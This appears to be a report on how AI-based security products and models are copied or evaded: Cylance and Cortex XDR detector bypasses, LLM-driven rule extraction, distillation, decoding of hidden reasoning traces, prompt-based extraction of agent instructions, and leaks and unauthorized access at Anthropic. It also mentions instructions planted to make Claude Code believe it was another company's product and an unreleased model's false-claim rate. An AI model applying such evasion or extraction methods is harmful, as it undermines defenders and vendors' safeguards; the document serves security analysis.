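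After the model scored a file, a second check compared the file with a few dozen known kinds of program and could override the score. The researchers guessed that Cylance had added this list to correct the model's mistakes. One entry was for an online game. Disguising malware as the game closely enough to trigger the exception looked impractical, because the comparison used thousands of features. But the entry was still a useful clue, because if Cylance had later retrained the model to accept the game, the model might have learned to treat text from the game as a sign that a file was harmless.

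Cylance's AI antimalware gave a password-stealing tool a score of −852, which rose to 999 when researchers added text from a game to the tool. In a wider test, the same approach got 340 of 384 malicious files (88.54%) classified as harmless. The analysis, the bypass and the blog post took about a week in all, according to SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*.

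Skylight Cyber published the method without first warning Cylance, because it did not consider the problem a software vulnerability. Cylance disputed that the method was a "universal bypass" but issued a fix within three days. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) reports that the method succeeded 50% of the time in Cylance's own tests, and notes that an attacker would need little effort at either rate. The fix added checks for tampering, made the model detect when a few features carried disproportionate weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate.

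The CERT Coordination Center judged that the remaining features "almost certainly" left enough room for similar attacks. It based this on the success of attacks on image recognition, and acknowledged that it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of program files made tampering harder. In September 2019, Skylight Cyber reported that the original method still worked on the home edition. Cylance said it had fixed the business edition, but the researchers could not check this. Neither account mentions criminals using the method.

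### Cortex XDR, read three times

Cortex XDR is an endpoint detection and response product, which means it watches what programs do on a computer and blocks suspicious activity. Between 2024 and 2026, three security companies published findings from its files on Windows computers.

SafeBreach's *The Dark Side of EDR* (2024), by Shmuel Cohen, reports that several of Cortex's rule files were plain text. One described the defence against ransomware, malware that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment. Cortex planted decoy files and stopped any program that changed them. To avoid false alarms, it hid the decoys from a list of legitimate programs, but it recognised those programs by a detail that an attacker could easily imitate. Cohen's test ransomware imitated this detail and encrypted the real files without touching a decoy. A second list of exceptions let him copy sensitive data, such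 as passwords, from the computer's memory.

Cohen then altered the rule files and ran his own code inside Cortex. Palo Alto Networks responded in *Proof of Concept (PoC) Bypasses Protection Modules in Cortex XDR Agent* (2024) that practical attacks required administrator rights, that an update blocked the technique, and that it knew of no malicious exploitation. The need for administrator rights makes it harder to attack a victim's computer, but it doesn't stop attackers from reading the files on their own computers, where they have those rights.

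Cohen had urged vendors to encrypt their rule files. InfoGuard's *Decrypting and Abusing Predefined BIOCs in Palo Alto Cortex XDR* shows that encryption achieves little on a machine the attacker controls. The researchers let Cortex decrypt the detailed behavioural rules in versions 8.7 and 8.8, then copied them from memory. They then worked out the keys, which appeared to be the same for every customer. The rules contained many exceptions, and one exempted any program that met a single, easily imitated condition from about half of the behavioural rules.

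InfoGuard reported this on 28 July 2025. Palo Alto Networks asked for more than the usual 90 days before publication, and InfoGuard agreed to protect customers. By 24 February 2026, Palo Alto Networks had released version 9.1 without the broad exceptions, though many individual rules still had their own. It had also changed the encryption, so the old keys no longer worked, but InfoGuard found that part of the key material was unchanged.

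The new encryption did not protect the rules for long. *Accelerating EDR Evasion with LLM-Driven Analysis* (Chester, 2026), published in June, describes recovering the version 9.1 rules with a language model. Adam Chester, of the security company SpecterOps, gave a copy of the product and a tool for turning compiled programs back into readable instructions to OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Cyber, and later to GPT-5.5-Cyber. A short script restarted the model whenever it stopped, and each run continued from the previous run's notes.

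| Material on the computer | What the model recovered | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern rules | An inventory of 6,358 entries and the decrypted rules | Text and byte patterns that trigger an alarm |
| Behavioural rules | 9,350 rules, 494 of them switched off on that computer | Actions that count as suspicious, and the exceptions |
| Learned models | Seven, each with a program to run it separately | Features, thresholds and the score of any file |

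Most of these figures come from the language model's own report. Chester checked a few of the rules with harmless tests, which set off the expected alarms, and used one exception to carry out an action that Cortex normally blocks. The thresholds he lists range from 0.27 for one type of script to 0.88 for Windows programs. The learned models combine many decision trees, like the *EMBER* baseline, but someone who has the files can run the models without having to reconstruct them.

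The rules also revealed what vendors know about their opponents. Chester's colleagues found rules from several vendors clearly aimed at the tools SpecterOps makes for simulated attacks. A criminal group could check in the same way whether a vendor had noticed its malware. A competing vendor would get thousands of finished rules and could see which threats they covered, whereas a surrogate would give it only predicted verdicts.

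Chester says SpecterOps has put every major vendor's product through the same process and holds the extracted rules and models, though he gives details only for Cortex. Elze (2026) makes a similar argument in *The Defensive Stack is Exposed*, based on work at another security company, TrustedSec. Elze reports that language models cut the analysis of five commercial products from weeks to days, with people checking the findings. Both companies sell simulated attacks and benefit from showing that defences fail. Still, InfoGuard had recovered Cortex's rules before either published, which makes the broader claim plausible.

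### Shipping a detector to its attackers

Encryption protects information from people who lack the key, but an antivirus product that works offline has to keep both its rules and the means of decrypting them on the customer's computer. The computer's owner can pause it, inspect its memory and restart from a saved copy as often as they like. They may not even need to find the key, because the product decrypts the rules for them, as it did for Skylight Cyber and InfoGuard.

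Vendors cannot reliably keep their products away from attackers. A criminal group can buy a licence through a front company, steal one, or copy the files from a customer it has already broken into. If every customer receives the same rules, one copy is enough to prepare attacks on all of them. The vendor sees none of this work, and the attackers can read the rules directly instead of running the millions of scans that AVHunter would need.

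Vendors can obfuscate their code to make it harder to follow, but this too has become less effective. Elastic, which makes a competing product, found in April 2026 that language models could undo some kinds of obfuscation in a reasonable time. It expects the makers of obfuscation tools to adapt. Encryption and obfuscation still keep out casual readers, and they may help a vendor argue in court that it tried to keep its rules secret.

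Vendors accept the exposure because a detector on the computer can stop malware before it runs, even when the computer is offline. They can keep other parts of the defence on their own servers. Chester points out that detection on the computer provides only a fraction of these products' benefit, since they also send activity records to the vendor for analysis. Someone who has read all the local rules may get past them and still trigger an alarm at the vendor.

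Elastic and the French company HarfangLab use open rules, which lets customers look for blind spots but also lets less skilled attackers read them, as InfoGuard notes. The case for secrecy depends largely on how much skill it takes to recover hidden rules, and language models have reduced that considerably. Ordinary customers of vendors that hide their rules still can't see them. In Cortex, a single exception covered half of the rules, and a customer who could read them might well have questioned it.

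There is little public evidence that criminals have extracted rules in this way, and neither InfoGuard nor Chester reports a case. Sophos has described a real attacker who got malware past endpoint products using virtual machines, repeated testing and human review. AI mainly helped to coordinate that work. The case shows that attackers study these products in private, but trial and error doesn't require reading any rules. Extraction would also be hard to detect afterwards, because an attacker who uses an exception correctly sets off no alarm, and an investigator who finds the malware may be unable to tell whether its author read the rules or got lucky.

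## How much of an AI agent's skill can be copied through ordinary access?

An agent whose language model runs on the vendor's servers leaves no rule files on the customer's computer. The customer receives the agent's verdicts as text, often with the searches it ran and sometimes with an account of its reasoning. Someone can train another model on that text, and US companies and agencies accuse Chinese competitors of doing so with millions of conversations. Experiments on mathematics and science problems have shown that a fair amount of skill can transfer this way. Evidence about security work is much scarcer, and much of what makes a security agent useful never appears in the text.

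### Learning from another model's words

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger model, the teacher. The term originally had a narrower meaning, according to *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a February 2026 article in the newsletter Interconnects. In 2015, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean used it for training a student to match the probabilities that the teacher assigned to its possible answers. Companies that sell access to language models usually withhold most of those probabilities, so people copying these models today train on the text alone. They are in a similar position to someone who can see a malware detector's labels but not its scores.

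The copier sends the teacher a large number of prompts and saves the answers. The student then works through each answer from the beginning, estimating at every point how likely each possible next word is. (Language models actually work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) The training program calculates a loss, a number that measures how badly the student predicted the teacher's text:

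loss = −Σ log p(word | prompt, earlier words)

The sum covers every word of the teacher's answer, p is the probability the student assigned to the word the teacher used, and log is the natural logarithm. Each word's contribution to the loss is zero when p is 1 and grows as p falls. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the total, which makes the student more likely to produce the teacher's wording.

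Suppose a teacher investigating a suspicious login searches for earlier logins from the same address, finds none, and continues with "widen the search". If the student gave those three words probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, the loss is 2.30 + 0.22 + 0.11 = 2.63. Most of it comes from "widen", the word that expresses the decision. After training on many similar records, the student might give "widen" a probability of 0.6, which lowers the loss to 0.84. The student is now more likely to widen a search that finds nothing, even though nobody wrote that down as a rule.

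If the copier had saved only the verdict, "malicious", the loss would have a single term. The student could reduce it with any shortcut that fit the training cases, such as treating every foreign login as malicious. A 300-word record gives 300 terms, many of them about what to check next and how to interpret the result. Copiers usually leave the tools' replies out of the loss because they want the student to learn to choose good searches, not to invent the results.

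### Answers, summaries and full reasoning

Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, measured how much the form of the training text matters. Their first teacher was DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight model that shows its full reasoning. They trained a small open-weight student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on R1's responses to 10,000 questions, then repeated the training with different parts of the responses. The table gives the student's scores on three standard tests.

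| Training text | Competition mathematics | Science and mathematics problems | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original student) | 71.2% | 28.3% | 28.9% |
| Answers only | 61.0% | 21.6% | 25.4% |
| Summaries and answers | 63.0% | 24.0% | 25.6% |
| Reconstructed reasoning and answers | 71.8% | 36.3% | 30.9% |
| Actual reasoning and answers | 72.2% | 43.7% | 33.2% |

Training on answers alone made the student worse on all three tests. Zhang and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers had already tuned it for the mathematics test, so further training could easily lower its score there. Training on the full reasoning added more than 15 percentage points on the science and mathematics problems but only about four on programming. A second student, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fell from 13.1% to 9.8% on programming even when trained on R1's actual reasoning, though it improved on the other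 two tests. Security skills may therefore not transfer as readily as mathematics, since investigating an alert also involves precise queries and commands.

The fourth row of the table matters because most commercial models show only a summary of their reasoning. Zhang and colleagues trained a separate model to write out detailed reasoning from a question, a summary and an answer. They trained it on examples from a weak open-weight model whose real reasoning they could see. The reconstruction doesn't have to match the commercial model's real reasoning, as long as it helps the student model learn.

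They then tried this on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, which hides its reasoning. Collecting 10,000 responses cost $173.28. Qwen scored 76.0% on competition mathematics after training on reconstructed reasoning, compared with 68.4% after training on answers alone. On the science and mathematics problems, it scored 43.7%, compared with 27.6%.

However, most of that gain was available without querying GPT-5.4 mini at all. The reconstruction model in this test had been trained using R1, and a student trained directly on R1's own reasoning scored 72.2% and 43.7%, and did better at programming. R1 was about as strong as GPT-5.4 mini, so its reasoning was equally useful for training. When the researchers replaced R1 with a much weaker open-weight model, the queries helped more. A student trained on reconstructed reasoning scored 31.6% on the science and mathematics problems, compared with 19.7% for one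 trained directly on the weak model's reasoning. Querying a commercial model is therefore most useful when it is much stronger than any model the copier can download.

More queries helped, but with diminishing returns. Going from 5,000 to 10,000 queries raised the score on the science and mathematics problems from 38.8% to 43.7%, and another 5,000 raised it to 44.5%. According to an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, the result also depends on how much computing power the copier has for training.

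### What an investigator's transcripts would pass on

Someone who wanted to copy the triage agent that handled the accounts clerk's email could buy a licence and save the transcript of each investigation. A full transcript would contain the alert, the searches and their results, some account of the reasoning, and the verdict. A student model trained on several thousand of these would probably learn the order of the checks, which searches are worth running, how much evidence it takes to close an alert, and how to write the report. These skills would be useful at any company that receives similar alerts.

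The student model would also learn the agent's mistakes. The triage agent that Bono tested closed some malicious emails as harmless, and a copier without independent labels would train the student to close the same kinds of email. Those mistakes would help an attacker looking for gaps, but a rival seller would have to find and remove the bad examples, which requires the expert labelling that copying was meant to avoid.

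Private data would transfer badly. The agent may know which provider the clerk's company uses for shared documents because an analyst saved that fact as a lesson. At best, the student model learns to look up a company's usual provider, and the next customer has to supply that information. At worst, it memorises the first company's provider and assumes every customer uses the same one.

The connections to tools don't transfer either. A transcript may show that the agent searched other mailboxes for the same link, but a student model can't do that until someone gives it a working search tool and permission to use it. The copier would have to build and test these connections for each product that customers use.

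A copier would probably have the most trouble reproducing how the agent handles cases that nobody asked it about. Mathematics questions are complete in themselves, so a copier can easily send thousands of them, but an alert is useful only if there is a network behind it, with records for the agent to search. To see how the agent handles a rare kind of intrusion, the copier has to experience one or build a convincing imitation. Ordinary alerts would not show this, because they repeat the same few situations, as nearly all the attack alerts did in the test by Tsegai and colleagues.

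That test also suggests that an engineer might gain more from reading a few dozen transcripts and rebuilding the harness than from training a student model on thousands. The researchers' harness worked almost as well with a small open-weight model as with the original, so most of the skill came from how the harness organised the work.

### Instructions and the division of work

An agent's instructions are easier to expose than its harness code because the language model receives them as text with the user's request and can repeat them. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier researchers who recovered hidden instructions by sending requests designed to make the model reveal them, or by training a second model to infer them from the answers. The model's reasoning is another possible source, since it may contain hidden instructions and safety policies.

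Someone who extracts an agent's instructions can't be sure they are complete or accurate, because a language model may leave parts out or add text that wasn't there. But the exact wording matters little to someone building a rival product. They can give the recovered text to another model, run the original agent and the copy on the same alerts, and edit the text until the results are close enough.

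How much a customer can learn about a multi-agent design depends on what the product displays. If a product built like the four-agent harness from Tsegai and colleagues displays the agents' messages, the customer can see how the work is divided. If it displays only the verdict, a copier has to test for one rule at a time. They might submit two nearly identical alerts, one with suspicious activity around it and one without, and see whether the product closes the second. This would show how the product treats a search that finds nothing, but not how many agents were involved.

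Ordinary code may control which agent runs next, check permissions or stop a search that takes too long. This code needn't pass through the language model, and the model can't repeat code it never receives. Someone copying the system can imitate what the code does, but needs access to the vendor's files to get the code itself.

### Hidden reasoning that came back out

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google hide their models' full reasoning partly to make distillation harder. The models still need that reasoning later in the same conversation, so the companies sent it to the customer in encrypted form, and the customer's software returned it with the next request. The companies didn't have to store it, but customers held encrypted copies of text they were not supposed to read.

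*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, August 2026) showed that a weaker model from the same company could often be made to write out a stronger model's encrypted reasoning. The researchers could not compare the result with the original, but on most of 120 programming problems its length closely matched the amount of reasoning the company had reported for billing. They estimated that decoding 10,000 records with one of Anthropic's cheaper models would cost about $720. All three companies involved received the findings before publication, and the method had stopped working by August.

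Others had already used a similar method on a large scale. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes an operation that began in the first week of July. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 16,000 matching prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. That is an average of four prompts per user over two days, which would hardly stand out on a single account. By 28 July, when OpenAI says it stopped the operation, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000.

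OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models. OpenAI did not publish technical evidence for this and told Johnson it was withholding further details for security reasons. It was also unsure whether all the activity was connected.

The August repairs left another route open. OpenAI's service has a feature called compaction, which condenses a long conversation into an encrypted record so that the model can continue working. *Stealing OpenAI Reasoning Traces via Compaction Smuggling* (Becker, 2026) describes how researchers at the security company Xint got the reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol into such a record and had two older models repeat it in plain text. The repairs had stopped customers from passing reasoning directly to a different model, but compaction ran on the model that had produced the reasoning. Xint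 found the flaw in August. OpenAI fixed it on 23 October and paid a $6,000 bounty.

Xint argued that the flaw made it possible to distil OpenAI's best models at scale. *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers* (Mascellino, 2026) points out that Xint did not report training a model on the reasoning it extracted. The experiment therefore shows that the reasoning was accessible, but its value for training a student model has to be inferred from other work, such as that of Zhang and colleagues.

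Hidden reasoning can also expose a customer's secrets. Panfilov and colleagues collected 6,708 agent sessions that people had published online and decoded the encrypted reasoning in them. They found at least one sensitive item in 328 sessions, or 4.9%. The sessions of real users contained 704 sensitive items, including 62 keys for online services and 33 passwords, and 64 of the 704 did not appear in the visible conversation. One common cause was a request to clean up a session before sharing it, because the model listed in its reasoning the secrets it had to remove. Security teams' agents handle more secrets than most, and a team that shared transcripts of its investigations could have made the same mistake.

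### Sixteen million conversations with Claude

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) is the fullest company account of distillation on a commercial scale. Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The company does not sell access to Claude in China, so the laboratories allegedly bought it from resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers.

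| Laboratory | Exchanges | Approximate share | What it sought, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 1% | Reasoning; grading of answers; inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | 21% | Reasoning and tool use by agents; coding and data analysis; operating a computer; image recognition |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 79% | Coding by agents; tool use and the coordination of tools |

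None of these targets is specific to cyber defence, but an agent that investigates alerts depends heavily on tool use and coordination. DeepSeek's requests also sought more than plain answers. Some asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might lie behind a finished response, much as Zhang and colleagues later did with a separate model. Others had Claude grade answers against criteria. A student model can learn from such grades by trying many answers and reinforcing the ones that score well, so the copier doesn't need the teacher model to demonstrate every task.

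When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to the new model within 24 hours. Anthropic observed this as it happened, before MiniMax had released the model it was training.

The totals can be compared with public datasets that researchers use for the same kind of training. One that Zhang and colleagues used has 114,000 examples, and its successor has 1.2 million. DeepSeek allegedly collected 150,000 exchanges with Claude, only slightly more than the first dataset contains, while MiniMax allegedly collected more than ten times as many as the second contains. If the count for MiniMax is right, Claude's answers could have been a major part of its training data. DeepSeek's exchanges are less likely to explain much of its progress, although it may also have collected answers from other companies' models.

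Anthropic said it had identified the laboratories with high confidence from network addresses, account details and other technical signs, and had traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers. It did not publish the underlying records. Anthropic also competes with these companies and used the findings to argue for restrictions on exporting advanced chips to China, so outsiders have reason to want evidence beyond its own statements.

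### An advisory with dates that do not fit

In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) issued a joint advisory that repeated the accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax and added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. They say the six companies have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation is the core of the companies' development strategy. The agencies also recommend defences, including subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers.

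The advisory's account of MiniMax comes closest to describing the copying of an agent. The agencies say that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming harness, to improve its M2 model in late 2025 and for its own software development. MiniMax also allegedly inserted instructions intended to convince Claude Code that it was a MiniMax product.

The agencies' account of DeepSeek has a serious problem with dates. They say that DeepSeek distilled 12 models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, and that it released R1 in early 2025. But *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (OpenAI, 2025) dates GPT-5, one of the 12, to August 2025, and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, another of them, in September 2025. Both models appeared after the period of supposed copying, so neither could have helped to train the original R1.

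The agencies may have meant the updated versions of R1 and V3 that DeepSeek released during 2025. This would explain some of the list, but not how DeepSeek could have copied GPT-5 by the middle of the year. It would also weaken the agencies' argument that DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. That figure is for the original V3, which is older than most of the models on the list.

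Someone most likely combined findings from different periods under one heading. The mistake makes the agencies' list poor evidence about which American models contributed to which Chinese ones. It does not clear DeepSeek, because Anthropic's accusation does not depend on the list.

Oddly, Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that anyone may download. Moonshot could have run that model on its own computers, so it did not need fraudulent accounts to collect the model's answers.

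### How much does distillation explain?

The agencies also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, had made a similar accusation in July 2026. China rejected it and said its AI sector had progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026).

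Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, joked in reply that Fable 5 became public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July, so Moonshot must have trained a new frontier model "in JUST 15 DAYS" (quoted in Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). This is a good argument against the idea that K3 was built on Fable 5, but a weaker one against the narrower claim that Moonshot used Fable 5's answers at all. Developers often finish a model with a shorter round of training on selected examples, and MiniMax had shown that a company can switch to a new teacher model within a day. Moonshot could also have copied older Claude models long before July, as both Anthropic and the agencies allege.

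Panfilov and colleagues found some independent evidence of a connection. When they started K3's reasoning with a short fragment of reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8, the rest of its reasoning and its answer shifted towards Claude's style, and some answers were almost identical to Claude's. Training on Claude's text would explain this, but the researchers called the analysis exploratory, and the text could have reached K3 indirectly, through public websites or another model. A similar style is also weak evidence of how much of K3's ability came from Claude.

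The AI experts Shen cites objected that the US officials had given no evidence, and some pointed to technical innovations in K3. Lambert raises a different difficulty in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*: the best open-weight models are now strong enough to act as teachers, so a developer can distil without using Claude or GPT, and an outsider often can't tell which teacher a model had. The results from Zhang and colleagues fit this view, since R1 taught their student about as well as GPT-5.4 mini did.

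Companies also differ in how much they need others' models. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, from June 2026, argues that independent laboratories distil because they lack good data, while those inside large technology companies can use data from the rest of the business. It noted that Anthropic had not publicly caught any large company distilling. The agencies' accusation against Alibaba three months later weakens that observation, though Alibaba may still depend on distillation less than a smaller company would.

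The evidence makes it likely that at least some of the accused companies collected answers from American models on a large scale. The claim that these answers are the core of Chinese AI development is much less certain. Testing it would require comparing two otherwise identical models, one trained with the copied material and one without, and only the accused companies could make that comparison.

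### Distilled models on security tasks

The most direct evidence on security work comes from OpenAI. *Combatting adversarial distillation*, which the company published on 20 November 2026, presents distillation as a safety problem and gives particular attention to cyber security. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026) summarises an experiment in which OpenAI trained student models on coding and defensive security tasks. Students that learned from the teacher's exact reasoning outperformed those that learned from high-level summaries. These students first trained on the text word by word, then went through a small amount of reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts.

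This result extends the pattern from mathematics to the kind of work security teams do. But it compares one student with another, and O'Shei's summary does not give the size of the difference or how close either student came to the teacher. OpenAI also used the result to justify hiding its models' reasoning, which benefits the company commercially as well as being a safety measure. O'Shei adds that in OpenAI's own tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. If those tests resemble what real copiers do, copiers will mostly get only summaries and answers from newer models.

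A state might value even a partial copy. CNAS (2026), a think tank in Washington, argues that Chinese models that matched the cyber skills of Claude Mythos or GPT-5.5 would help groups such as Volt Typhoon break into American systems. Defenders use the same skills to find flaws in their own software, so a student model trained on defensive work could also be useful for attacks. Its usefulness would depend on how much of the teacher's skill it acquired, which OpenAI's comparison does not establish.

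A copy of a general model's security skills can also fall behind quickly. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that its models' success rate on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a specially prepared system, had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. Someone who spent those three months making a perfect copy of GPT-5 would have ended up with a model that solved about a third as many challenges as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

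## How do model files, code and playbooks leave a company?

A thief who wants an agent's code, playbooks or weights needs the files themselves. A company may publish them by mistake, a supplier may give the wrong person access, an employee may take them, or an intruder may break in. Most of the well-documented cases from 2026 involve source code, and one of the largest involved no theft.

### A debugging file in a public package

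On 31 March 2026, Anthropic released version 2.1.88 of its programming agent, Claude Code, through npm, a public service from which developers download software. Companies usually publish such programs in a compressed form that computers can run but people can hardly read. Their engineers trace errors with a source map, a file that links the compressed version back to the original. VentureBeat (2026) reports that Anthropic left a 59.8-megabyte source map in the release, and that anyone could use it to recover about 512,000 lines of the original code.

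By 4:23 that morning, US Eastern time, an intern at another company had posted a download link on X. Within hours, developers had put copies all over GitHub, the main website for storing and sharing code, and thousands of people were reading them. Anthropic withdrew the package but could not recall the copies. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*, expected some developers to build open-source versions. They had little to work out for themselves because they had the roughly 1,900 files that Anthropic's engineers had written.

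Anthropic described the leak as "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach". Roy Paz, a researcher at the security company LayerX, told Nolan that someone had probably taken a shortcut around the normal release safeguards. Anthropic denied this. An early version of Claude Code had exposed its code in a similar way in February 2025, and any changes Anthropic made after that did not prevent this leak.

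### What readers found in the harness

The leaked code was the harness for Claude Code, a programming tool. The case is therefore only an analogy for cyber defence, but an agent that investigates alerts also needs a harness.

Claude Code's memory has three layers. The first is a short index, always in the model's context, that records where information is kept. The second is the set of files holding that information, which the agent opens when it needs them. The third is transcripts of old sessions, which the agent searches for particular terms but never rereads in full. The agent updates the index only after it has successfully written a file, so failed attempts don't clutter its memory. It is instructed to treat its memory as a hint and check it against the code. A security agent could use the same rule, because a saved lesson about a company's usual file-sharing provider may be out of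 date.

A developer who writes as alex000kim read the code on the day of the leak and described its permission checks. Every command the agent tries to run on the user's computer goes through 23 numbered security checks. Anthropic added one of them after an outside researcher reported a way around the existing ones. VentureBeat warned that attackers could now consult these checks when designing malicious software projects.

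The code also showed how Claude Code divides work among several agents. Anthropic had written the whole procedure as instructions to the model, including "Do not rubber-stamp weak work", rather than as ordinary program code. A customer might have extracted those instructions by prompting the model, without any leak.

The engineers' comments would have been much harder to get by asking. One, dated 10 March, was about compaction, which condenses long conversations. Compaction had failed at least 50 times in a row in 1,279 sessions, and 3,272 times in one session, wasting about 250,000 calls to the model each day. Anthropic fixed this by having the software stop trying after three failures. A rival who reads that comment learns the fix without having to run the product for thousands of users to discover the problem. Other comments gave test results for a model that Anthropic had not released.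 Its eighth version made false claims 29% to 30% of the time, compared with 16.7% for the fourth.

The biggest unreleased feature was KAIROS, a mode that keeps the agent running in the background and tidying its memory while the user is away. Readers also found a setting that sends decoy tools to anyone recording the traffic to train a rival model. They could not always tell what the code referred to. VentureBeat took the codename Capybara to mean a variant of Claude 4.6, but a draft announcement that Anthropic had accidentally exposed a few days earlier described it as a new and larger class of model.

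The leak did not include the model weights or the code that runs only on Anthropic's servers, and Anthropic said that it exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials. Anyone who wanted to use the harness still had to pay for Claude or connect another model.

VentureBeat thought the leak would let competitors build similar agents for a fraction of the cost, but gave no evidence that anyone had. Some developers played the leak down because Google and OpenAI had already published the code of their own programming agents. Alex000kim replied that those companies had published toolkits, not the full workings of their main products. Alex000kim also argued that exposing the unreleased features did more harm than exposing the code, because Anthropic can rewrite its code but competitors will still know its plans. That second point seems right for large competitors, which already have working harnesses.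 A small company might gain more from the code, given how much the harness mattered in the test by Tsegai and colleagues.

### A contractor's login and a guessed address

A week after the leak, on 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company did not release it to the public. In testing, it had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to about 50 organisations, among them Microsoft, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, so they could repair their software before attackers had a comparable model.

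A small group of outsiders began using Mythos the same day. They belonged to a private channel on the chat service Discord whose members look for information about unreleased AI models. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report of 21 April, they guessed the model's web address from how Anthropic had named its other models' addresses. A person working for one of Anthropic's contractors appears to have helped.

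*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the group's guess at the address relied on information about Anthropic's practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, a company that supplies training data for AI models. The address alone should not have been enough to gain access. The group apparently depended on the contractor's permission to use Anthropic's services, and the contractor's systems did not stop people without that permission from using Mythos.

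Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments", and that it had no evidence that its core systems were affected. It did not name the contractor. In *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*, Jungco described the investigation as ongoing and the full scope of the access as unclear. Anthropic does not appear to have published the outcome.

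None of these reports says that anyone took Mythos's weights. The group could use the model, and Anthropic could end that access by closing the route. Bloomberg reported that the group had used Mythos regularly for two weeks and still had access when the story appeared. They could have kept anything the model produced in that time, including descriptions of unfixed flaws, and Anthropic can't take that material back. The members said they were just curious, and Bloomberg reported that they had not used the model for cyberattacks.

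David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random Discord group could get in, China already had. He offered no evidence, and a well-funded spy agency doesn't necessarily know what a contractor's employee knows. His stronger point was that, by his estimate, thousands of people at the chosen companies had legitimate access, and each was a possible way in.

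### People who already have access

The person at the contractor was an insider, someone who misuses legitimate access. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* gives this person a more central role than The Next Web does, reporting that the worker used their own access to get into Mythos's protected environment and then opened the model to colleagues. Either way, the worker passed on use of the model, probably because that was all they had. A contractor that tests a model needs to send it questions but has no reason to access the server that stores its weights.

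An engineer who trains a vendor's detector needs the weights, the labelled files and the test sets, and may copy them to another computer as part of normal work. The files are often small enough to take quickly. An 18-gigabyte language model would cross a one-gigabit office connection in about two and a half minutes, and a 40-page playbook fits in an email. The largest models would take much longer to move, and a monitoring system would be more likely to detect the traffic.

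Analysts and administrators at the vendor's customers have less access to models but more access to playbooks, lessons and case records. They can take some of this information without copying a file, by photographing a screen or remembering which senders the filter exempts.

Insiders can also keep access they no longer need. In September 2026, the security company CrowdSec disclosed that someone had copied about 170 of its private code repositories, which store a program's files and their history. The Hacker News' *CrowdSec Says TanStack npm Attack Led to Copy of 170 Private GitHub* (2026) reports that the intruder got in through a former employee's account, using an access token stolen in an attack on TanStack, a set of free programming tools. The former employee may have done nothing wrong. If they had left before the copying, closing their account would probably have prevented it.

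### Break-ins through developers' tools

The break-in closest to a theft of AI security software began with Trivy, an open-source security tool from Aqua Security that checks other software for known flaws. Developers often run Trivy automatically whenever they build a new version of their product, on a computer that usually also holds the passwords and keys needed for the build.

Microsoft (2026) describes how attackers put credential-stealing malware into official releases of Aqua's Trivy scanner, an attack that came to light on 19 March. They got in using access left over from an earlier incident that Aqua had not fully cleaned up. Anyone who ran the altered scanner risked exposing the credentials for their own code.

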